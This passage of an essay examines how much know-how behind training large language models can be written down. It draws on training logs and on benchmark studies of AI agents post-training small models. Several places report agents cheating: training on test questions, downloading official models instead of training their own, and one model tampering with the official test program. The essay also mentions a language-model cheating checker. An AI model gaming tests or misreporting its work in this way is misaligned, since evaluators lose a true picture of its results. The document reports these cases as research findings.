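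Engineers using the formula still have to decide what to measure, such as the number of calculations or the training time. One alternative design had an efficiency gain of 1.03 when Microsoft AI counted calculations, but only 0.82 when it counted training time on its own machines, so the company kept its existing design. Another company with different software might reasonably have switched. Microsoft AI had also seen some improvement with its own tokenizer, but chose a publicly available one because it worked with the company's existing tools. An outsider who read only the list of settings would probably take this choice for a technical preference.

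Choosing some settings takes experience with another stage of training. Many teams lower the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak by the end of pretraining. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because it had found that the model then did better after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. Someone who had worked only on pretraining would be unlikely to discover this.

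Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its code, data and experiments, lets outsiders see how such decisions are made. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes of one safeguard, "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." Another entry compares two schedules for the learning rate. Marin preferred cosine, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, and noted that the other, WSD, "isn't terrible". Yet it used a WSD-style schedule for its model with 32 billion weights. The index doesn't explain why, but it was probably because WSD holds the rate steady until near the end, which suits a team that expects to change its plans during the run.

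### Running thousands of processors

When Meta trained OPT-175B in 2021, its engineers did a great deal of infrastructure work by hand, including roughly a third of the restarts. Later teams have automated much of this work. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 processors, had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and software handled about 99% of the recoveries. About 90% of the time in MAI-Thinking-1's pretraining run went to useful training, compared with little more than half for OPT-175B. The two measures differ slightly, but the gap is large.

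Some of the relational knowledge for this layer is also being published as rules of thumb. *notes on pretraining parallelisms* records advice about how to divide a model that is too big for one processor. The default is to give each processor a fraction of every layer's weights and have it collect the rest just before it needs them. Engineers should move to something more complicated only when the number of processors requires it.

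Software can also contain faults that its users don't know about. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training off the ground* describes a memory problem in a public NVIDIA library. The library was meant to store weights in 4 bits each, but it also kept a second copy with the rows and columns swapped, so the model took up as much space as it would have with 8-bit weights. The knowledge was explicit, in that anyone could read the code and a machine could run it, but that did not help an engineer who had no reason to look there.

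### Watching a live run

Marin's 2025 log of its 32-billion-weight model shows the kind of judgement a live run requires. The team reused the recipe from a model a quarter of the size. The run went roughly as planned for about 70,000 steps, except that the loss kept spiking and then recovering. When Marin published the graph, some people said the run was doomed, others hedged, and some whom the team trusted said privately that the spikes were probably fine. The team decided to accept a spike if the model recovered quickly and stayed on course.

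The team took precautions anyway, limiting the size of each update more tightly and, on a tip from an outside researcher, Luca Soldaini, skipping steps whose updates were unusually large. It also accidentally switched off one of its safeguards for about 6,000 steps. At around 80,000 steps the loss spiked and did not fully recover. The Marin log's comment on the cause is "I dunno why." The team rebuilt the optimiser's records, which helped for a few thousand steps, and tried a different optimiser, which also failed.

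Marin finally stopped the spikes by adding QK-Norm in the middle of the run. QK-Norm rescales the numbers the network compares when deciding which earlier words matter. The loss was back on course after about 6.5 billion tokens according to the log, or 10 billion according to the retrospective and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The engineers already knew about QK-Norm. They thought it was a good idea but didn't think they needed it, because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had both been stable without it. Though experts, they were like Ryle's chess player, who knows the maxim but doesn't see that it applies. The retrospective concludes that the cause lay in the part of the network that QK-Norm changes. That is a reasonable inference, since the fix worked, but Marin points out that the Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm.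 Nobody has fully explained why this run needed it.

People looking at the same graph gave opposite advice, so there was no agreed rule to write down for telling a harmless spike from a fatal one. As with the mechanic's pump, a program might learn from enough graphs which spikes will pass, but it would not learn from them how much computing Marin was willing to risk.

Sometimes a graph reveals a fault that the team was not looking for. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text did not change. A fault in the model should have affected both, so the team suspected the order of the data. Its program had shuffled N blocks of data with the formula

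p(x) = (a x + b) mod N

where x is a position in the sequence and p(x) is the block that goes there. As long as a and N have no common factor, every block appears exactly once. But suppose N = 10 and b = 0. If a is 1, the order is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is no shuffle at all, and if a is 9 it is 0, 9, 8, 7. If the blocks are sorted by topic, the model then reads long stretches on a single topic. Marin switched to a more thorough method, and the shift did not recur.

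### Deciding what counts as better

Marin's tests turned up another fault. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. The training data contained the test questions. This normally raises a score, but the copies were in a different format from the standard test, and the model did worse on the standard format. The team had already changed its program to leave out the file containing them, but one of its computers had kept an older version.

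Microsoft AI avoids this by keeping nearly 40 private test sets. For pretraining, it prefers to measure loss on them instead of counting correct answers. If the model gave a token a probability p before seeing it, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one tenth. Loss takes little compute to calculate and is less sensitive to formatting. Microsoft AI has found that formatting details can mislead even experienced researchers. In one public programming test, for example, the prompt and the problems mark the end of a line differently.

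Insiders could describe these traps, and Microsoft AI has now described several. But it cannot say which early measurements best predict how useful the finished model will be. It calls this a fundamental open challenge, so nobody has this knowledge, even tacitly.

Teams have begun to make one part of this judgement explicit. According to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), which reproduces a post by Percy Liang, Marin publicly predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a model with 129 billion weights. The finished run's loss was slightly lower. Outsiders can check such a forecast, and a team that makes several will learn how far to trust its small trials. But the forecast covers only the loss, and people still have to decide whether a model with that loss is worth training.

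### Post-training and putting the parts together

Post-training involves many more experiments than pretraining because each one is cheaper. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert describes work on Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the research institute Ai2. From mid-July to late November 2024, a team of more than 20 people evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, including a few from competitors. They ran at least 80% of their experiments on a model with 8 billion weights, and only a handful on the largest, with 405 billion. Lambert thinks two to four focused engineers could apply a similar approach now. He estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources needed to repeat well-documented work.

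Some of post-training depends on what people currently find acceptable. Microsoft AI describes balancing refusals of unsafe requests with helpfulness on the rest as a key technical challenge. It has written internal safety tests to guide this, but somebody has to decide whether a refusal is prudent or merely annoying, and opinions about that change. Researchers have started testing whether AI agents can do other parts of post-training.

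The last item in the inventory is the organisation that combines everyone's improvements into one model. Lambert writes that laboratories closely guard the structure of their training teams. In his account, a laboratory can do a lot of good small-scale research and still fail because it cannot combine the results. The few people who make the final decisions about architecture and data are a bottleneck, and adding more of them does not seem to help. He calls managing "yolo runs" (large runs that go ahead without a separate test of every change) a coveted skill. He relies partly on private conversations with leaders at AI companies, so readers cannot check how typical his examples are.

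Lambert's advice also conflicts with RAND's. He wants companies to avoid information silos, though he accepts that the best employees will always hold a lot of know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation as the central principle of security because it reduces the number of people who know everything. They acknowledge that the strictest measures would restrict daily work. Compartmentalisation also makes resignations more damaging. If only two people understand how the layers fit together, one resignation halves the number of people who could explain a failed run.

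### Sorting entries from the logs

The entries below come from the records of OPT-175B and Marin's 32-billion-weight model. "Partly collective" means the answer depends on what the team, or the wider field, accepts at the time.

| Entry | Run | Kind of tacit knowledge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine failed, so put the job back in the queue | OPT-175B | None, because it is explicit | Later teams turned it into software |
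| A bug in the parallel code spoiled early trials | OPT-175B | Relational (unnoticed) | The team could describe it once it was found |
| Restart only where the loss scale is at least 1 | OPT-175B | Relational, until the paper appeared | It took experience to find and one sentence to state |
| The simpler optimiser stalled, so go back | OPT-175B | None, because nobody knew | Somebody had to try it |
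| Give up run 11 and start run 12 | OPT-175B | Partly collective | The team had to agree when a run was bad enough to abandon |
| Skip steps with unusually large updates | Marin | Relational (known elsewhere) | Another team's public code did it, but Marin needed the tip |
| A safeguard was off for about 6,000 steps | Marin | Relational (unnoticed) | The settings recorded it, but nobody looked |
| Spikes are fine if the loss recovers | Marin | Partly collective | Experts saw the same graph and disagreed |
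| The training data contained test questions | Marin | Relational (unnoticed) | A strange score led the team to look |
| The shuffle left the data in long stretches | Marin | Relational (unnoticed) | A jump in the loss led the team to look |
| An extra safeguard seems harmless, so use it | Marin | Partly collective | The team decides how much evidence is enough |

Six of the 11 entries are relational, and in four of those the team had not noticed something. None is clearly somatic, although an engineer's eye for an unhealthy curve might be. The sample is small, and a different choice of entries would give different proportions. A log also can't include faults that nobody has found yet, so the true number of unnoticed details is bound to be higher.

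The partly collective entries are few, but they are decisions about whether to continue, stop or trust a result. The team could write down each decision, but it would have had more difficulty writing a rule that another team, with a different budget and tolerance for risk, could follow to the right decision.

### How much nobody could write down

No published study appears to measure directly how much of the know-how behind a frontier model cannot be written down. It is also unclear what unit to use, since one log entry may matter more than a hundred others. One workable test would be to give two equally able teams the same computers and a laboratory's complete records, but let only one team work with people who had done the original run. The difference in time or quality would measure what personal contact adds. The test would cost thousands of dollars an hour for each team, so nobody is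 likely to pay for it, and the evidence has to come from events that happened for other reasons.

Companies pay a lot to hire people from their rivals, and they would have less reason to do so if documents held all the know-how. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper had left it for Anthropic. Lilian Weng was reportedly rejoining OpenAI, which made her the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year.

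But a company may want a researcher for her general ability, her reputation or secrets that she could write down in an afternoon. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information from applicants. Such information would be explicit or relational knowledge. And if the most important know-how belonged to whole teams, hiring one member should achieve little. Meta spent heavily on prominent recruits, but several soon left, perhaps before they could contribute, so it is hard to learn much from this case.

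Another sign is how quickly others catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the lag between the best open models and the best closed ones at roughly four months. So whatever the leading companies have not published doesn't seem to hold others back for years. The short lag limits how much delay secrecy and tacit knowledge can cause together, and knowledge that nobody could write down must account for only part of that delay.

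However, the lag between open and closed models could mislead in either direction. Developers of open models can train on the output of closed ones, a practice called distillation, which lets them copy a result without learning how it was achieved. Microsoft AI avoided distillation for MAI-Thinking-1, though it accepts that the method is faster. Companies may also hold back their best models, which would make the true gap longer. Above all, the teams behind open models also have experienced engineers, so a short lag doesn't show how far an unskilled team would get with the documents.

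Attempts to reproduce a model come closer to Collins's test. When neither model saw worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It did worse overall when they saw examples. Undocumented know-how might explain some of the shortfall, but so might different training data or the tests themselves. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published result on one task even when they ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, so they suspected that OpenAI had tested it differently.

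Marin did better, with its finished model averaging 65.2 over 19 tests. OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model, scored 63.2, Google's slightly smaller Gemma 3 scored 65.1, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 68.1. A public project can evidently match some of a large company's published models. But Marin had more than documents to draw on. Outsiders who saw its graphs sent advice, and about 30% of its main training mixture was synthetic text, which may have carried over some of what other developers' models had learned.

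Marin's engineers started with far better documents than Collins's laser builders had, including working code. They still made mistakes that the documents might have prevented, as with QK-Norm, and they found most of the faults they had missed by seeing something go wrong. This suggests that only a small part of the know-how can't be written down at all, but that a team with all the files would still need time, computing and some failed runs of its own before it could use them well. Lambert's figure of two to four engineers for repeating a documented recipe fits this, but it assumes the engineers already know how to train models.

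## Testing whether AI agents can do the practical work of training models

Watching an AI agent train a small model is far cheaper than having two human teams repeat a frontier run, one with help from the original engineers and one without, which would cost too much. Each attempt by the agent needs one rented processor for ten hours, costs about $30 or less, and leaves a log of every command the agent entered.

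### Ten hours to improve a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced the task that several later studies have used. An agent gets a base model (one that has been pretrained but not post-trained), a graphics processor, internet access and ten hours to make the model score as high as possible on one test. It gets no starting code, data or settings. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests. The tests include school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (AIME 2025), short programming problems (HumanEval) and function calling (BFCL), where the model must turn a request into a correctly written command for another program.

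Rank and colleagues compare the results with the official models, the versions that the developers post-trained and released themselves. They combine the seven tests into a weighted average, in which the weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (official score − base score)

Official post-training raised the average score from 1.7% to 29.2% in competition mathematics and from 1.5% to 85.0% in function calling. A one-point gain in competition mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as one in function calling.

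The best agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands. It scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. Some of that gain may only reflect learning to answer in the expected format, since the base models scored 18.1% without further training when Rank and colleagues first showed them a few worked examples. Agents have improved since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists a score of 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working through the company's Codex program.

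Agents also beat the official models in a few narrow cases. One agent raised Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where the official version scored 67%, although Google needed its model to do many other things. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading an official model instead of training their own. A language model checks each run for cheating, and flagged runs get the base model's score.

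### Carrying out a plan and changing it

A final score doesn't show whether an agent followed one plan well or replaced a bad plan with a better one. To find out, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs in *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They defined a strategy as a combination of training method, data source and order of stages, and called everything else execution, including fixing bugs, formatting data and tuning settings.

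They split the distance between an agent's score V and the best possible score V* into two parts:

V* − V = (V* − V*(s₁)) + (V*(s₁) − V)

Here V*(s₁) is the best score the agent's first strategy could give if carried out perfectly. Suppose an agent scores 55 with a strategy that could give 60, while another strategy could give 80. Better execution can recover 5 of the missing 25 points, but the agent has to change its strategy to get the other 20.

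Agents almost never changed strategy between training experiments. Of the 1,338 runs, 900 got as far as training a model, and most of those trained several in a row. Lim and colleagues compared 3,557 pairs of consecutive training experiments and found that the agent changed strategy in 74 of them (2.1%). It switched method in 35 cases, switched data source in 38, and changed the order of stages in one.

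The first training strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. In the runs where Lim and colleagues could identify that strategy, Claude Code began 72% of the time with full supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers and all its weights can change. Codex began 90% of the time with a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights and needs less computing power. The same difference appeared for every combination of test and base model.

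The 2.1% is probably somewhat too low. Lim and colleagues could identify the source of the data in only 1,401 of the pairs, and the 38 changes among those amount to 2.7%. They also sorted data only as public, self-generated or mixed, so replacing one public dataset with another did not count as a change of strategy. Even at double the 2.1% rate, an agent would change strategy only about once in 24 opportunities.

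It is harder to say how often an agent should change its method. Nobody gave human engineers the same ten hours, so there is no normal rate to compare with. Switching can also make the model worse. Lim and colleagues describe five runs in which an agent switched methods. The model improved in four, sometimes by less than a point, and got worse in the other.

### Giving an agent written experience

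Lim and colleagues then tested whether agents stuck to their plans because they lacked experience. They used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to train one base model, Qwen3-1.7B, for three of the tests. Each setting had three runs of ten hours on four processors. The agent received three kinds of help:

- a journal in which it recorded plans, results and lessons, so that it could find them again later
- a skill library, which condensed 908 documents from open-source training projects into short files on matters such as known pitfalls, data formats and silent failures
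- an evaluator, another copy of the same agent, which examined each saved model on request and suggested what to do next

The table shows percentage scores on two of the tests and, for all three, the share of the gap between the base model and the official model that the agent closed.

| Setting | School mathematics | Programming | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64.7 | 32.0 | 48.6% |
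| With all three kinds of help | 77.3 | 62.8 | 75.1% |
| Without the journal | 74.5 | 50.2 | 65.5% |
| Without the skill library | 73.1 | 54.5 | 66.6% |
| Without the evaluator | 68.2 | 42.6 | 56.8% |
| Official model | 88.7 | 66.5 | 100% |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the programming test. On competition mathematics, the agent itself read and wrote roughly 14 million extra tokens, but the score rose by only one problem out of 30, which could easily be chance. The agent with help also used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens as the agent alone, so some of its gain may have come from extra work.

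The help did not make the agent change its strategy. Lim and colleagues tracked the evaluator's suggestions in one run of each test. The agent adopted all 22 that concerned execution and none of the 21 that would have changed the strategy. In the programming run, the evaluator recommended reinforcement learning after 11 of the 14 evaluations. It wrote in the journal that the agent should "ABANDON FURTHER SFT". The agent wrote reinforcement learning scripts but never ran them, and trained 14 versions of the model with SFT.

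Lim and colleagues counted a suggestion again each time the evaluator repeated it, so the 21 refusals may involve only two or three different ideas. Still, the agent had a new result each time a suggestion was repeated, and it refused again.

The agent also added nothing to the skill library for others to use, although the library included instructions for adding a skill. It consulted the library an average of 18 to 60 times per run, depending on the test.

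### One instruction from a person

A human reviewer could change the plan before training began. On competition mathematics, the agent proposed supervised fine-tuning, and the reviewer asked it to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent did this competently and dropped a preparatory stage it found unnecessary, but it then stuck to the new plan just as firmly. The runs reached their best scores early, and most later attempts scored zero.

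Lim and colleagues also took a finished run for each test, restarted it from a model saved midway through, and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy for the remaining time. In other copies of the run, they asked the agent to reconsider its strategy without naming another.

| What happened after the halfway point | School mathematics | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
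| The agent carried on by itself | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| A person asked it to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| A person told it which strategy to use | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

The named strategy gained up to 17.44 points. When the agent was free to reconsider, it chose to continue with supervised fine-tuning every time. Lim and colleagues conclude that agents can carry out a different plan when someone chooses it for them, but do not decide to reopen a plan themselves.

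The school mathematics run that Lim and colleagues interrupted was a poor one. Left alone, it finished at 47.76%, while runs with the same three kinds of help averaged 77.3%. The instruction raised its score by 17.44 points to 65.20%, which is still below that average. In programming, the interrupted run finished level with the average. So a person's instruction improved weak runs, but the experiment gives little reason to think it would do the same for a typical one.

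Lim and colleagues also chose the moment and the new strategy after seeing how each run ended. A supervisor watching a live run would have to judge without knowing the outcome, as Marin's engineers did when experts disagreed about the spikes in their graph.

### Which know-how the writing supplied

The skill library contained what Collins would call relational knowledge, such as recipes and pitfalls that practitioners know and could tell a newcomer. An agent can use this knowledge almost as soon as it reads it because it can already write code and run scripts, whereas a human beginner would first need months of practice with the tools.

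The advice that the agent ignored was in writing, so the experiment does not show that judgement about strategy cannot be written down. Ryle's chess player could not see which maxim fitted, but here the evaluator named the right one in the agent's own journal, and the agent did not follow it. The evaluator ran on the same model, so the model could evidently produce the right advice. It seems to have lacked a disposition to act on the advice more than it lacked knowledge.

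If so, training could perhaps supply it. Lim and colleagues propose making "continue or switch" a separate decision after every evaluation, and rewarding agents according to which of two copies of a run did better. The source of the advice may also have mattered. Developers train agents to follow people's instructions, and an agent could reasonably treat an evaluator's suggestion as optional. Lim and colleagues did not give the agent the same sentence both as a person's instruction and as an evaluator's suggestion.

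Their experiments also used an older model, Opus 4.6, which was more reliable in preliminary runs than Opus 4.8, Opus 5 or Fable 5. The newer models either varied a great deal from run to run or contaminated their training data with test questions. Fable 5's best programming run reached 54.3%, compared with an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6 without help. But in one competition mathematics run, Fable 5 spent about 72% of the time investigating why training was slow, and in some runs it tampered with the official test program. Excluding such runs makes the comparisons cleaner but leaves open whether newer agents are just as unwilling to change their plans.

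### Three systems that might weaken the finding

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote down human experience as workflows and rules for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. The rules tell the agent, for example, to do a small trial before a long run and to check how the test presents its questions before preparing data. The PostTrainBench score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gain with GPT-5.4 is hard to tell from chance, since Rank and colleagues measured the same setup at 20.2 without help, three points below Yu and colleagues' starting score.

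Yu and colleagues tested the rules on one of the base models by removing one part at a time. The agent scored 32.6 with the full set of rules and 26.7 with none. It scored 29.1 without the data rules, 24.1 without the record-keeping rules, 24.0 without the evaluation rules and 20.2 without the training rules. In three of the four cases, an incomplete set of rules was worse than none. This could be due to chance, since they report no repeated runs, but the rules may also depend on one another. When the evaluation rules were missing, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%.

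These are mostly gains in execution, as Lim and colleagues would predict. But one rule affected strategy by requiring full fine-tuning where Codex would usually choose a kind that needs less compute. A written rule can evidently set the first plan, much as the human reviewer did. AutoTrainess agents also began trying other methods after the first two hours, though Yu and colleagues did not measure how often the strategy changed.

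*TrainExplorer* addresses strategy directly. Its developers collected more than 300 research papers on training, and a planning agent picks out methods that suit the task. Three other agents then repeat a cycle in which one proposes a change, another builds it and the third compares the result with the earlier version. Each cycle changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused any difference. With the model GLM-5.2, the system scored 39.0 on PostTrainBench, compared with 31.7 for Claude Code using the same model. It changed its training method or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, while Claude Code did so 9.5% of the time.

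This is the best evidence that written knowledge can widen an agent's choice of strategy. For one of the base models, removing the planning step lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the rule about changing one component at a time lowered it to 34.2. But people designed the loop to call for a new proposal in every cycle, so they had in effect already made the decision that Lim and colleagues found missing. The developers acknowledge that the library may offer too little guidance in fields where few papers exist. That limit would also apply to much of the unpublished know-how at leading companies.

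Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave agents much more freedom and time. Four agents running Opus 5.5, with eight processors each, worked for 104 hours to turn the base model Qwen3-4B into a good general model. They had tools for running jobs, starter code and a pool of public data, but no research advice. On six tests they could use during the work, they raised the model's average from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for one official version. On six similar tests they did not know about, their model scored 48.2 and the official version 47.9.

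The agents' model was well ahead of the official version on multi-step tasks, which require a series of actions, but behind it on logic and mathematics. Without the multi-step tasks, its average on the unseen tests would have been about four points below the official version's, under the limits on answer length used during the work. Two other official versions, which reason at length before answering, scored higher still.

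The agents did change their methods, moving from SFT to reinforcement learning, then averaging the weights of several models, and finally training the result on its own best answers. One agent read its model's failed answers and found that many repeated the same phrase endlessly. Reinforcement learning did not fix this because the model chose its words partly at random during training and so rarely got stuck, whereas most of the tests made it choose the most likely word each time. The agent switched a quarter of the training answers to the tests' method, and its next model scored 57.3, compared with 49.7 before. All four agents adopted the change within six hours of its first use, helped by the notes and code that the first agent shared.

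That is know-how an agent found for itself and put into words for others. But the agents wrote nothing for one another in the first 15 hours, and started after the human operator told them that only the team's best model would count. One agent fetched another's model 56 seconds after being told this.

The choice of data was much narrower. All four agents settled on the same public dataset within the first hour, and none of them properly compared it with another. It made up 76% to 87% of the public examples in their first mixtures. Two later attempts to start from different data scored lower, and the agents dropped each after one round. They often checked the format and length of their examples but seldom checked whether the answers were correct.

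| System | What people supplied | Model used by the agents | Result | Changes of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTrainess | Workflows and rules | GPT-5.4 | 23.2 to 26.9 | Some, but no measured rate |
| TrainExplorer | Research papers and a loop that calls for new proposals | GLM-5.2 | 31.7 to 39.0 | 37.5% of consecutive runs |
| Athanor | Tools, starter code and public data | Opus 5.5 | 15.9 to 67.3, on different tests | Several methods, one main dataset |

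Athanor weakens the claim that agents cannot change a training plan by themselves, but it does not show why these agents could. They had a newer model, teammates, and about 3,300 processor hours, compared with the ten that PostTrainBench allows. The starter code also already included reinforcement learning and averaging, which made trying them less risky. Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment only once, and they say their agents' search was narrow in a way that resembles what Lim and colleagues found.

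### Conventions that an agent does not know it lacks

In all these tasks, the agent can see from its score when something is wrong. But in an established code base, an agent can break a local convention and see no sign of it, much as Marin's engineers did not notice that one computer still held an old data file. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PRAXIS* by having an agent write missing functions for specialised software projects. It produced fully correct code for only 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it all the existing code that each function depended on helped a little, and adding summaries of that code hardly helped.

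In one task the agent had to set up a program that finds relevant documents and answers questions about them. Its code ran without an error but failed every test because it broke two rules that nobody had written down. The project put each user's question into a fixed phrase before converting it to numbers for comparison. The documents needed the same phrase, but the agent left it out. The agent also failed to register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program would look for it, so those parts used a different model without warning. The agent's notes show no sign that it suspected it was missing something.

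Jiang and colleagues had the agent practise first. Their system removed the body of an existing function, asked the agent to rewrite it, ran both versions on the same inputs and returned any differences. The agent recorded what it learned in short notes, each attached to the relevant code. When it later opened that code during a real task, the notes appeared automatically. The success rate rose to 32.1%.

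| Version | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 19.1% |
| With the complete system | 32.1% |
| Notes from reading the code instead of practising | 27.5% |
| Notes that the agent receives through a search | 28.2% |

Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge tacit and say that reading the code cannot recover it. Their results only partly support this, since notes made by reading the code still produced about two thirds of the gain. In Collins's scheme the conventions are relational tacit knowledge, because someone who noticed one could state it in a sentence. Two engineers sorted 75 of the notes and found that the largest group, about a third, were rules specific to the project, such as how it calculates a reward.

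Delivering the notes without being asked matters most for people planning a handover. Even with a perfect manual, an agent may never open the right page because it has no sign that the page exists. The benefit varied widely. With GPT-5.5 the system raised the success rate from 16.0% to 42.8%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0% to 27.5%. The gain was less than four points in the reinforcement learning projects, which are closest to this section's subject.

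### Choosing the question

A company that trains models has to decide which questions are worth asking and when an answer is good enough, as well as improve test scores. In all these experiments, people made both decisions by choosing the tests and how to score them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually build their own tests, but add that this would need checks against agents that learn to please the evaluator. The experiments did not test whether such decisions depend on norms that agents could share.

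Scores on the tests people have chosen are rising fast. On PostTrainBench, Claude Code scored 9.9% with Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and 17.1% with Opus 4.5, from November 2025. *TrainExplorer* lists a score of 32.9% with Opus 4.8. But better execution also raises scores, so the rise doesn't show that agents have become more willing to abandon a failing plan.

### Adding an insider to the test

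None of these studies compares written know-how with the help of a person who has done the work and has to judge without hindsight. A company could do so by giving agents the same model, the same test and the same ten hours in five conditions:

1. The agent works alone.
2. It also has the company's written know-how, such as logs, recipes and a skill library.
3. It has the same documents, and an engineer who has trained such models watches the run. She can send it an instruction whenever she likes.
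4. It has the same documents, and receives the engineer's instructions from an earlier run at the same hours, with nobody watching.
5. It has the same documents, and someone with no experience of training tells it to change strategy halfway through.

All instructions should reach the agent by the same route, so that it has no reason to trust some more than others. The final score should come from questions the agent has never seen, as in Athanor, to make cheating less useful. The engineer should not know how similar runs turned out.

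Three runs in each condition would not be enough. If σ is the typical spread between runs and d is the difference worth detecting, each condition needs about

n = 16 σ² / d²

runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The spreads in Lim and colleagues' main comparison ran from about 4 to 10 points on the two easier tests. With a spread of 8, three runs would reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points, while ten runs would detect one of 10. Fifty runs at $30 each come to $1,500 for the processors, plus the cost of the agents and of the engineer's time, which would be about 100 hours.

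If agents do as well with the documents alone as with the engineer's help, the company has written down what this task requires. If her replayed instructions work as well as her live help, somebody could add her advice to the documents. If the beginner's order works just as well, the agent needed an interruption more than expertise. But if only the runs she watches improve, her skill lies in seeing what to change in a particular run, and the company should keep her involved while the agents train its models.

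## Judging whether AI agents can hold collective knowledge

If an agent chose its own tests and decided how to score them, as people did in the training experiments, it would need to know what its team or the wider field accepts as a good result. That is collective tacit knowledge, and Collins has argued for more than thirty years that machines cannot acquire it.

### Collins's case against machines

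In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins extended his conclusion about the crystal-growing program to computers in general, arguing that they seem competent because their users supply the missing social knowledge. He disagreed with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that computers could not be intelligent because they had no bodies. Collins thought the obstacle was that nobody could raise a computer in human society, as Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I*.

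In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he predicted on this basis that no computer would pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers, unless it was embedded in human society. He also predicted that small improvements to existing techniques would not embed it.

Language models have since become fluent, and Collins has adjusted the argument. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, accept that neural networks come much closer to being part of human societies than earlier programs did. They think something is still missing, and their reasoning has three premises:

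1. Scientists use collective tacit knowledge to decide which new claims deserve attention.
2. They acquire it through a general scientific training and then through talk, mostly spoken, in small groups of experts who control who may join.
3. Language models learn from writing, and nobody invites them into those groups.

Collins and Thorne conclude that a model can repeat such a judgement once people have written it down, but cannot make one at a research front, where little has been written. They make an exception for "hypernormal" fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely about methods that progress means solving set puzzles. Much of the routine work in a training run might qualify, but Marin's decision about its loss spikes would not, because experts disagreed about it.

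In this version of the argument, the main obstacle is that agents can't hear engineers talk to each other. A company could give its agents access to those conversations.

### Eight reasons to ignore a paper

The main evidence for the role of talk is a small survey. Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor who claimed that the standard type of detector could not work. One called the paper "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it. Collins asked why and compiled eight reasons.

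He gave one reason himself, which was that a physicist's training directs her attention to some journals and assumptions and away from others. The physicists gave the rest. They said they had never heard of the journal or the author, and had never seen him publish anything similar. They also said that the author had achieved little, that the same few people kept citing each other, that the paper belonged to an outdated, cranky tradition of attacks on relativity, and that something about its style was wrong.

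An agent could look up several of these facts, such as the author's record, in a database. It could also count citations, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone could say how much mutual citation is too much. They joke that their own paper, which cites 16 works that Collins wrote or co-wrote, might fail the test.

The physicists could put most of their reasons into words when asked, but an outsider given a list of those reasons would not know when to set them aside. Ryle's chess player had the same difficulty with his maxims. Joseph Weber's colleagues considered another of his unlikely claims because he had earned their respect. A program that rejected every unusual claim would have rejected Weber's, along with those of an unknown physicist as able as Einstein.

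This makes it plausible that such judgements depend on belonging to the group. It doesn't show that a language model would get them wrong, because Collins and Thorne do not report asking one whether the paper was worth following up.

They also worry about models that learn from speech without control over who is speaking. Closed groups protect a science from cranks and political pressure, and a model that took in everything would lose that protection. The worry is reasonable, since Collins and four co-authors found in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) that models are vulnerable to manipulation. This concern applies less to an agent that reads only its own team's messages, because the team has already decided who belongs.

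### Whether the models improve or people write more

Anyone who thinks models only repeat what people have written has to explain why they keep getting better at puzzles. Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the others. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. The contestant should switch to B, because the car is there two times in three.

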